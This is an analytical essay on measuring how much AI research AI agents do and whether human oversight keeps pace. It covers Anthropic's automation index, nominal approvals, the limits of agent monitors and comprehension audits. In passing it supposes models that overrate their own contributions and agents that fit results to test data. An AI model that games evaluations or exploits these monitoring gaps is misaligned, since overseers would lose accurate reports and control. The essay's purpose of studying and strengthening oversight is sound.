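Any list of human tasks may become outdated as AI takes over more of the work. Epoch AI concedes that AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and that a list based on human workflows would then miss what mattered. It gives the example of a memo summarizing the main findings, which may become unnecessary because AI systems could have other ways to inform each other. In a project with a human approver, however, that memo may be the only account of the research the approver reads. Dropping it would make the research more efficient but leave the approver knowing less about what they were approving, and a task list that omitted the memo wouldn't show this.

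### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic soon applied the scale to a whole company. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The first measurement is a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index by examining internal work records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack and other documents. Anthropic says it used its own models to rate the work.

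The 26% of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" is the share at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of what Anthropic measured was at AL5. By subtraction, more than 64% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than 10% was at AL2 or below. Most of the research in August was therefore a collaboration under close human direction, while people directed a fast-growing minority more loosely.

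Any such percentage depends on how the company weights its tasks. Suppose a team spends 99 hours at AL4 fixing bugs and one hour at AL1 deciding which model to train next. The share of its work at AL4 is 99% if the company weights tasks by hours, but 50% if it counts each activity as one task. If the company weighted tasks by their effect on the next model, the one-hour decision might outweigh the bug fixing.

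A rising AI-led share also doesn't show that people have stopped doing any of their work. If a company keeps all its human-directed research and adds 35 units of AI-led work for every 100 units it already had, the AI-led share goes from zero to 26% (35 out of 135). The added work might be small experiments that nobody would have had time for. To tell help from replacement, an assessor would want the amounts of work at each level in February and August as well as the shares. If the human-directed amount had fallen, replacement would be the better explanation.

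Having Claude rate its own work is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across companies. The direction of any error is hard to guess, since a model could overrate its own part in a project or credit people with decisions they merely confirmed. The written records are also a problem, which replacing the rater would not solve. Even an honest rater could mistake an unread approval for supervision, and agents may have written some of the messages and documents that the rater consults.

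To test the ratings, the people who did the work could rate a random sample without seeing Claude's answers, and the company could publish how often their ratings differed from Claude's. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Their duties would include monitoring these measurements.

Some outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". These findings fit an index with most of the work at AL3 and none at AL5, but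 they don't test the 26% figure. In its own account, METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even evaluators with privileged access could not always tell what the records meant.

### The border between AL4 and AL5

The example project closely fits the description of AL4. The agents completed most of the work from a high-level request (the opening paragraph). The researcher approved the outputs and arguably corrected the course by refusing two code changes. The description does not cover whether the researcher followed the reasoning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) makes the same objection to Anthropic's figure, because the definition of "leads" does not require understanding.

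Of the three people who might approve the finding that the stricter filter is better, the researcher who directs every step is working at AL3 or lower. The close reviewer is at AL4, and so, on paper, is the colleague who just clicks. The scale therefore doesn't distinguish the reviewer from the colleague, which an assessor of nominal approval needs to do.

The definition of AL5 could help, depending on whose version one uses. Epoch AI's wording is "little or no human involvement", and three hours of approvals in a week might well count as little. Mint describes AL5 as AI that works without a human in the loop to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution. By that description, a project stays below AL5 even if a person only writes the opening paragraph or only clicks to approve.

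The score also depends on whether the assessor counts the project as one task or as eight decisions. If the assessor counts eight, the choice of research question is at AL0, assuming the researcher thought of it unaided. The levels of the other seven depend on what approving a launch covered, which might be the hypothesis and design behind it or only the use of the processors.

| How the assessor counts | At AL0 | At AL4 | At AL5 | Average level |
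|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Eight decisions, if an approval covers everything behind the request | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Eight decisions, if an approval covers only the code, launch or conclusion submitted | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Eight decisions, if an approval of about a minute counts as "little" involvement | 1 | 0 | 7 | 4.4 |

The same week therefore counts as not autonomous, half autonomous or seven-eighths autonomous, depending on how it is counted. Averages hide the difference, since the project scores 4.0 both as a single task and on the reading that puts half its decisions at AL5. The levels are also ranks rather than quantities, so averaging them means little. The third row of the table seems the fairest reading, because the researcher did have a say over the code, the launches and the conclusions, however briefly, and nobody asked about the rest. But a company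 that prefers to report no autonomy can truthfully do so by counting whole projects.

The reverse problem arises when a company changes its approval rules. Suppose the company in the example removes the "approve" button and the agents produce the same filter from the same paragraph. If the project is rated as one task, its rating on the index moves from AL4 toward AL5, although the button was a formality and the research is identical. If the company keeps the button but its researchers gradually stop reading, the rating stays at AL4, even though the review that the button was supposed to guarantee no longer happens.

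This is more a limit on how Epoch AI's scale can be used than a fault in the scale. Epoch AI designed it to track how much of the work AI performs, and the reviewers' attentiveness hardly matters for that. The limit becomes serious if people use "none at AL5" as evidence that humans still direct the research. Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which publishes similar figures, has proposed a value at which these measurements would trigger limits on development.

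### Managing by exception

A company can also stop asking people to approve each step. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described this in a 2026 post titled "Steps of AI Adoption", which Bodkin and colleagues quote and summarize. At step 3, the development process is automated and people manage by exception, handling only the cases flagged for them. The safeguards are automatic reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, with no requirement for documentation that a human could understand. Step 4, which he calls "AI-native", has hundreds to thousands of agents, most of them started by Claude, while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception." Cherny put Anthropic at step 3 and "pushing toward 4".

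His account informally describes how a company adopts AI and doesn't measure research, so it isn't a rival result to the index, but the two are hard to reconcile. At AL4 a person approves the outputs, whereas under management by exception no person reviews most outputs. Work at step 3 could therefore count as AL5 under Epoch AI's wording, even though Anthropic found nothing at that level. Perhaps people at Anthropic approve the finished product and leave the intermediate steps to automatic review, in which case both descriptions could be true of the same project.

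On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this arrangement is close to level 9, because an automatic reviewer determines what the person hears about. It could still be an improvement on the example project, even though the researcher there saw every code change. The 180 minutes that the researcher spent on all the requests would allow half an hour for each of six flagged cases, which is enough to open the code and question a result. Whether this is better depends on which cases are flagged. For example, a reviewer that looks for dangerous commands may not flag an experiment that runs safely but supports a false conclusion.

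Under management by exception, the "checked by" column of the decision table lists an automatic reviewer instead of the researcher, who appears only for flagged cases. Step 4 would change the first row as well. Suppose the company had a standing instruction to make its small models cheaper to train, and Claude, acting on it, wrote Monday's paragraph and started the agents. The researcher would then have proposed none of the eight decisions, and the only human contribution would be the standing instruction, which someone else might have written months earlier. The list of decisions should therefore begin with whatever started the project, even if that happened long before the first request for approval.

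## Checking whether review took place

The decision table for the example project lists the researcher as the person who checked the code, the launches and the conclusions. The evidence for that entry is a log of 166 decisions, which proves only that someone entered them. To find out whether the researcher also reviewed the work, an assessor can compare the amount of work with the time the researcher spent on it, and look for questions and corrections, which reading usually produces.

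### Why approval turns into a formality

The most basic reason is volume. AI agents write code much faster than anyone can read it, and a company can always start more agents. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the quantity of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. Any competent engineer might be able to follow each of the 120 code changes in the example project, but they all arrived in one week.

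A good track record also makes checking seem less worthwhile. Anthropic reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most complex tasks. It's reasonable to check a reliable colleague's work less closely, but reviewers learn how reliable the work is partly by reviewing it. Someone who has stopped reading it will learn of new errors only when something breaks.

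As errors become rarer, they also become easier to miss. A reviewer who has found nothing in 50 changes doesn't expect to find a bug in the next one, unlike a reviewer who finds one in every third change. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers stopped the one dangerous command in a session much less often when it came after 50 or more requests than when it came early. Tiredness or growing trust could also explain that fall, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects from that of rarity. If the example project's requests arrived evenly over five days, the researcher passed the fiftieth on Tuesday.

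Deadlines add to the problem because a delay is visible immediately, while a missed error may surface months later in someone else's project. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes carelessness under time pressure as one way faster AI progress could weaken oversight. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, which removes one incentive to hurry. But an approver whose agents sit idle until she answers still has a reason to answer quickly.

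Personal responsibility has the opposite effect. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without verifying it. This supports the example company's rule of one approver per project, since the researcher can't assume that somebody else has read the code. However, accountability can only make people want to check, and doesn't give them more time to do it.

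These causes reinforce each other. A reviewer with too much to read starts skimming and finds fewer errors. The agents' record then looks better than it is, which seems to justify more skimming.

### How much one person can read

Suppose a person can carefully read 400 lines of code an hour. The true pace depends on the code, since a new training algorithm takes longer to follow than a list of settings. At 400 lines an hour, the week's 30,000 lines would take 75 hours to read, or nearly two working weeks. The researcher spent three hours on everything, including the 40 launches and the six conclusions.

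| Reading pace (lines an hour) | Hours needed for 30,000 lines | Share readable in three hours |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 150 | 2% |
| 400 | 75 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 15 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 100% |

At the pace in the last row, the researcher would have had to read almost three lines a second for three hours, with no time left for the experiments or the conclusions. That is too fast by any reasonable estimate of careful reading speed, so the researcher didn't read all the code.

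This calculation rules out one defense of the approvals, but it doesn't show that they were worthless. The 30,000 lines may include program-generated files or drafts that were later replaced. The researcher might also have checked the code without reading it, for example by running it on a case with a known answer.

The average of 65 seconds per request could also come from very uneven attention. If the researcher had spent ten seconds on each of the 160 code changes and launches, that would have taken about 27 minutes and left roughly 25 minutes for each of the six conclusions. This would be a sensible way to spend three hours, and much better than spending a minute on every request, because the company will act on the conclusions. An assessor should therefore ask for the time spent on each request as well as the average.

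Reading everything is even less realistic across a whole company. If 300 such projects ran at once, reading every line would take 22,500 hours a week, the full working time of more than 560 people. Any company that uses agents on this scale has to review selectively, so an assessor needs to know who chooses what people read and how they choose it.

### What an assessor can read from the records

The software that engineers use to propose and approve changes keeps a detailed history, and some evidence suggests that this history reflects the quality of review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty, so a reviewer who is trying to follow the code will probably have questions. They also cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, which found that participation in reviews predicted the number of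 defects after release.

The example company's records could provide five measures of review, each of which can mislead.

| Record | What would suggest real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | More time on long or risky requests | A window left open over lunch looks like careful reading. An expert who has followed the project all week may need only a minute. |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | Questions about particular lines | Reviewers may talk to colleagues instead of writing, comment only on trivial matters, or paste in comments that an AI system wrote. |
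| Edits after review | Changes that respond to the reviewer's questions | Good code needs few edits, and many edits only affect names or layout. |
| Refusals | Refusals with specific reasons | A low rate fits both excellent work and an inattentive reviewer. |
| Share approved automatically | A low share, so that people had the chance to look | People may click through whatever reaches them, and a low share means more requests to click through. |

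The last measure, the share of automatic approvals, is the easiest to misread. In the example project it is zero because the company's rules send every request to the researcher, and zero looks like the best possible value. If software approved most requests, the researcher would have more time for each of the rest, as under management by exception, even though the share would look alarming.

Corrections are ambiguous in a similar way. Anthropic reports that the success rate of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic treats the rise as evidence that the code works, which is plausible. But users who stop checking the agent's work also stop correcting it, so the rate could rise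 partly because people check less. Requiring that the agent "clearly succeeded" gives some protection against this, to the extent that the judge can recognize errors the user missed.

Bodkin and colleagues make the related point that a count of how often people intervene in an agent's work treats different kinds of intervention the same. A person may step in after studying the code and finding a flaw, or may see that a program has crashed and tell the agent to try again.

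They suggest looking at more than code review, because companies may start checking work in other ways. Transcripts of people's exchanges with agents could show how specific the instructions were, whether anyone questioned the agents' choices, and how often and for how long people inspected the results. An assessor could also check whether the project's documentation is accurate and whether people revised it. For the example project, one question from the researcher about how the agents chose the filters would be better evidence of review than another hundred approvals. Most of these measures need access to a company's internal data, and nobody has tried them yet.

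Good values on all these measures would prove little. Bodkin and colleagues say that stable values don't show that understanding is good, nor do worsening ones show that it is bad, and they set no level below which review has failed. They would use the measures to decide which projects deserve a closer look, which seems right. If a company made comments per line a target instead, its reviewers could easily meet it by writing more comments.

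### Review in open-source AI projects

The best public data on review comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who studied AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. They covered 2,135 projects from 224 organizations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. A merged pull request is a proposed change that has been added to a project's shared code. The study compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with October 2025 through June 2026.

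Their software looked for signs of AI use, such as a line that a coding tool adds automatically to describe its contribution. It found them in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

The table compares the two periods, leaving out accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. The last two rows follow from the study's published counts.

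| | January to March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes with at least one human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Checking only whether a person had reviewed each change would have shown little difference, but human comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half. Most of that drop came from changes getting larger, since comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Reviewers seem to give a change roughly the same attention whether it has 400 lines or 800, as one would expect if there were more code than they had time to read.

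The decline could have less worrying explanations. The line counts include generated files and copied third-party code, which rarely need comments. Automated reviewers may now catch small mistakes before a person sees them. The decline was also nearly as steep where the software found no sign of AI, so either AI wrote much of that code undetected or something else changed how people review. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive of reduced attention".

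Some of the study's other comparisons depend on which projects are counted and how they are weighted. Changes with detected AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. Among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, the share of changes with a human review fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. But it was still 44% in projects active in every quarter, so much of the apparent fall came from a change in the mix of projects. The study selected these accounts by volume alone, so some may run ordinary scripts instead of AI.

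With these cautions, an assessor can compare the example project with the data. At the early 2024 rate, 30,000 lines of reviewed code would receive about 119 human comments. At the June 2026 rate for changes with detected AI use, they would receive about 43. If the researcher wrote none, which is far below either figure, the assessor would have good reason to ask what the review consisted of. The lack of comments wouldn't prove neglect, because colleagues in one company can discuss code aloud, while open-source contributors can often communicate only in writing.

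### Reading and monitoring inside AI companies

Some employees of the leading companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He added that human researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models drive. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the Astra model read what another had produced. He said people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. Anthropic quotes an employee who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

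These are three people, one of them pseudonymous, and Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI, so they may not be typical. A scientist could also leave the code to agents and still review the research by examining every chart and rerunning every surprising result. But the three know their own working habits better than any outside observer does, and their accounts make it hard to assume that an approval at such a company means a person has read the code.

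At Anthropic, software already does much of the first review of AI agents' work. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. That month it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or one in 47,000.

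A second system examines the agents' transcripts afterward. Each week it flags about 100,000 for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a human. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts through this channel.

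Someone may still look at the rest, because the employees who start the agents may also examine what the agents produce. Unlike a research reviewer, the monitors look for immediate threats and for troubling behavior that develops gradually across several agents, so they may not flag a false research conclusion if the work behind it was harmless.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of a research process as the extent to which people understand it and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. Nominal approval can leave what they call an oversight gap, the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, working hours and tools that make oversight possible. A company may have this capacity and still not use it, either because it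 decides that review costs too much or through neglect.

In the example project, the researcher could have read 16,000 lines in a 40-hour week at the assumed pace, a little over half the total. The three hours spent on review were enough to read at most 1,200 lines carefully. The researcher did not have time to read everything, but also did not use most of the available time for review. Hiring another reviewer would add reading time, but it might not increase the share of that time spent on review, because the new reviewer would face the same deadlines and the same temptation to press the approve button.

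Automation can narrow the gap. Agents that write code and run experiments give people more time for checking, and their logs make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which few employees would accept for themselves. Chan and colleagues add that more capable systems might make fewer errors than people do, which would reduce the need for oversight.

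Automation can also widen the gap. There is more output to check and possibly fewer researchers to check it, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge that helps them spot errors. Faster progress also makes each decision matter more, because the next model might be a much bigger step than new models are today. The time agents save can make things worse too, if people use it to start more projects. The researcher in the example didn't have to write any code that week, so an assessor could reasonably ask how they spent the time saved.

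Nobody can calculate the gap as a single number because people disagree about how much oversight research needs, so Chan and colleagues focus on changes in that need rather than its absolute level. They propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time. This would show whether review was shrinking as output grew, but it raises privacy concerns.

Chan and colleagues also propose sorting AI-produced code and analyses by how closely people oversaw them and counting the defects in each group. A company might learn, for example, that work approved at a glance has twice as many defects as work that somebody studied. Reviewers tend to study the riskiest work most closely, however, so the comparison could make close review look useless or even harmful. The results also come late, because defects may take months to appear. Chan and colleagues expect this to take the most effort of all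 the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

### When people handle only the exceptions

There is a serious case for letting software review everything and sending people only the exceptions. Engineers already rely on a great deal of code that nobody reads. Chan and colleagues draw an analogy with programming languages, where programmers write in a language people can follow and a compiler translates it into processor instructions that hardly anyone reads. Compiler bugs are so rare that checking every translation by hand would be pointless. If agents became as dependable, reading all their code would be pointless too.

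The analogy is imperfect because an agent does much more than translate. The researcher's opening paragraph didn't specify which filters to compare or how many runs to do, so the agents had to decide, and those decisions could be wrong even if the code was correct.

Anthropic provides some direct evidence for automated review. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge it. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Engineers whom the company ranks among the best in the world at building such systems had missed those bugs, so automated review can evidently find errors that skilled people miss. But the test included only bugs that people had missed, so it can't show whether the reviewer would also find the bugs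 that people catch, which it would have to do to replace them.

Sometimes people can check the outcome instead of the work. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. People could see the drop in errors without studying every fix, though reading some of them might still have been worthwhile to find side effects. In the example project, the small model's test scores are an outcome of this kind. They are convincing only if the comparison was fair, so a researcher with three hours available might do best to check that first.

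Handling exceptions also works only if people can keep up with them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that computer security analysts face thousands of software alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security monitoring centers report burnout. A long list of exceptions can therefore produce the same fatigue as a long list of approvals. Anthropic's 50 transcripts a week avoid this problem because one person could review them in 25 hours, at half an hour each. However, people then rely on software to choose the right 50 out of 100,000.

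People can test that choice by reading a few items that the software did not flag. Suppose that 12 of the 120 code changes in the example contained a serious flaw and that the automated reviewer missed them all. A researcher who picked five changes at random and read them carefully, which would take about three hours, would have roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one flawed change. Over four such weeks, the chance would be nearly 90%. Random reading won't catch every error, but it could reveal fairly soon that the automated reviewer was missing too many.

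Bodkin and colleagues value automated review as an additional safeguard, but they argue that it can't substitute for human understanding until someone has demonstrated that it is adequate. That is a reasonable demand of a new method, but ordinary human approval would have trouble meeting it too, given how few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped the dangerous command. For the example project, the fair comparison is between an automated reviewer and the 65 seconds per request that the researcher actually gave, because nobody was going to spend 75 hours reading the code.

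## Examining whether the approvers understand the work

Even if the researcher in the example project had spent 75 hours reading all 30,000 lines of code, they might not have understood the research. A person can follow a program line by line and still not know why the agents compared these two filters, or what has to be true for the comparison to be fair.

Suppose the agents adjusted the stricter filter until the small model did well on a set of test questions, then used the same questions to show that the filter works. An approver who looks for visible defects will find none, because the code has no bugs, every experiment finishes, and the summary reports the scores correctly. The design is still wrong, because the agents have fitted the filter to the test. To refuse on those grounds, the approver has to know that researchers must tune and test on separate questions, and which questions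 the agents used for each. An approver can also miss a wrong conclusion in this way. If repeat runs of the same model typically differ by half a point, a gain of 0.3 points is very little evidence of improvement, but it looks like progress to anyone who doesn't know how much the runs vary.

A clear written explanation from the agents doesn't solve this. Lumbroso argues in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) that an approver can't tell from the wording whether an explanation informs them or merely wins their approval. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025, but people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.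 An approver therefore needs something to check the explanation against and enough knowledge to do so.

### How automation can weaken understanding

The argument that automation erodes the knowledge people need to supervise it goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied industrial plant operators who watched machines handle routine control and took over when something went wrong. She argued that people learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the effect, and that this knowledge becomes harder to recall the less they use it, so operators who only watch lose the knowledge they would need in an emergency. She worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. AI companies may be in a similar position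 now, since most of their senior researchers learned the work before agents could do it.

Bainbridge also doubted that paperwork would keep operators attentive, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The example company's approval log has the same weakness. She noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the researcher in the example spends an average of 65 seconds on each request. Her argument about fading skills applies to research better than her argument about emergencies, because a plant operator may have only minutes to act, while a researcher can usually wait a few days before approving a conclusion.

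Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend her concern to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An approver has to judge each decision as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's goals, plan and past actions, and they argue that current software isn't designed to support this.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but there is now some experimental evidence about programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and to retrieve records while handling missing ones. A random half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that was able to write the complete solutions.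 Afterward, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI.

The developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The Decoder puts the averages in the paper's chart at around 50% with AI and 65% without. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

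How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four developers let it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions about it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the two who asked questions may have been more curious or more able. Still, their scores suggest that people can delegate the writing and understand the result if they then ask questions about it.

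The experiment tested people learning an unfamiliar tool, not experts reviewing work in their own field, and the quiz followed within minutes. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, because people don't even have to compose questions, but they didn't test this. Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) analyzed data in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap can't be attributed to AI. An auditor should be equally careful when comparing a researcher's polished report with the researcher's answers in an oral exam.

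### A minimum level of understanding

If using AI can reduce understanding, it would help to know how much understanding oversight requires. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum comprehension people need to preserve oversight, autonomy and accountable participation while AI assists them. Below this threshold, people still follow oversight procedures but can no longer effectively contest the AI system's output.

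Lin and colleagues break the threshold's requirement into three parts: people must be able to verify results, they must work with AI in ways that preserve their comprehension, and their institutions must support both. The threshold doesn't limit how much work AI does or require anyone to reconstruct all of the AI's reasoning, so the researcher in the example could be above it without having read most of the code.

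The proposal doesn't say where the threshold lies for any particular job. It may be impossible to set one level for everybody, because adequate understanding, *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues, depends on who has to understand what, and for what purpose. The researcher needs to know enough to reject a bad filter, whereas an executive may only need to know enough to decide whether to use a good one. Lin and colleagues suggest periodic checks without AI help, but Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't explain how to run such checks at a leading AI company, or what the company must do if its staff fail. Their comprehension audit is meant to specify both.

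### The comprehension audit, step by step

A comprehension audit is an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of research show independent auditors that they understand it. Each examination covers one contribution, a substantial piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and for which some person or team is accountable. The week's work on the text filter, with its 120 code changes and 40 experiments, would be one contribution. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results, in this case the researcher, is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

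The auditors are technical experts who first learn the company's systems much as a new employee would. They then follow its projects and choose which contributions to examine, within a fixed budget. They might choose one because it is important or new, because review comments have become rare, or at random. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. Unless a case was chosen at random, they can drop it if the risk looks low or the records show that people were closely engaged, and write a short report explaining why.

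The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which leaves too little time to fill gaps in its understanding. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyze them or compose answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after accepting the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they accepted it.

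The questions ask for three depths of understanding, depending on the topic.

| Depth | Topics | What it might mean for the text filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behavior of the code, research process | Why the agents compared these filters, and what the code does with a page it cannot read |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | How large the improvement was, and which runs looked odd |
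| Limited | Inner workings of models, root causes of their behavior | Nothing beyond what the field already knows about why filtered text helps a model learn |

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented cases, which they wrote with a Claude model's help. In one, a team has built software that ranks experiments and automatically promotes the best model. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague opens the code and finds that it instead fills in their missing scores with typical values. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, even though a person had reviewed every code change. An auditor with a fixed questionnaire would probably have accepted the leader's first answer.

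The auditors give one of three grades:

- A pass requires that, for every important question, at least one contributor can give an adequate answer.
- A conditional pass is for a gap in a less critical part, or for knowledge that left with a departed colleague. A manager gets a deadline for closing the gap.
- A failure follows from any significant lack of understanding in an important part. One critical gap is enough.

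People don't fail for poor scientific judgment alone. In the other invented case, an engineer gets a strange benchmark result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. He knows what might have gone wrong but admits he can't justify treating the first run as an outlier. He passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous. Passing him gives people less reason to hide their mistakes and ensures the grade measures only understanding. But a contribution can therefore pass even if its evidence doesn't support its conclusion, so a company still needs other ways to check whether its research is right.

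Contributors see a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. They or their managers can then appeal to a review board, which is supposed to rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team can't win by studying after it. Any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team understands what it had missed. If the researcher in the example failed, the company could not release a model trained on the filtered text, even to its own staff. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. No individual is supposed to face discipline or a worse performance review.

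### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small share of a company's work, but a random sample can still reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail, one randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability *p*, the auditors need

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

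If 25% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of finding at least one, the formula gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), which is just over 16, so they need 17 audits. If only 5% would fail, they need 90. Bodkin and colleagues give these values:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
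| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that the auditors choose projects at random. If managers could steer them toward well-documented ones, 17 clean audits would mean little. If the auditors follow warning signs instead, they will probably find failures sooner, but their results won't show how common failures are across the company.

The calculation also assumes the outcomes are independent. Suppose a quarter of a company's teams have stopped reading what their agents produce and would fail every audit, while the other teams would fail none. If all 17 audits fall on four randomly chosen teams, the chance of finding a failure is only 68%, because repeat audits of the same team add no information.

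A further assumption is that the auditors recognize every failure they meet. If they recognized only 60%, the 25% failure rate would look like 15%, and they would need 29 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure also doesn't show how common failures are, because even at a true rate of 5%, 17 audits have a better than even chance of finding at least one. A clean result isn't conclusive either, since at a failure rate of 16%, all 17 audits would still come back clean about 5% of the time.

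### Objections to the audit

The most basic objection is that no AI company appears to have tried this. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real-world experience and call their grading rubrics immature. They propose a three-month trial of about 22 audits with no binding consequences. Auditors would grade separately at first, and one criterion for success is that they agree at least 90% of the time. The trial would take auditors roughly 1,000 hours, or about 45 per audit. But if it found hardly any gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

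People could also cram. To discourage this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on the short notice, the ban on AI-generated answers, and follow-up questions that expose rehearsed answers. They also hope that protecting individuals from punishment will reduce the temptation. These measures should work better for a large system built over months than for the example project, since a researcher with two days' notice could learn a lot about one week's work by questioning the agents. Someone who crammed would understand the filter, but too late to have caught an error before approving it.

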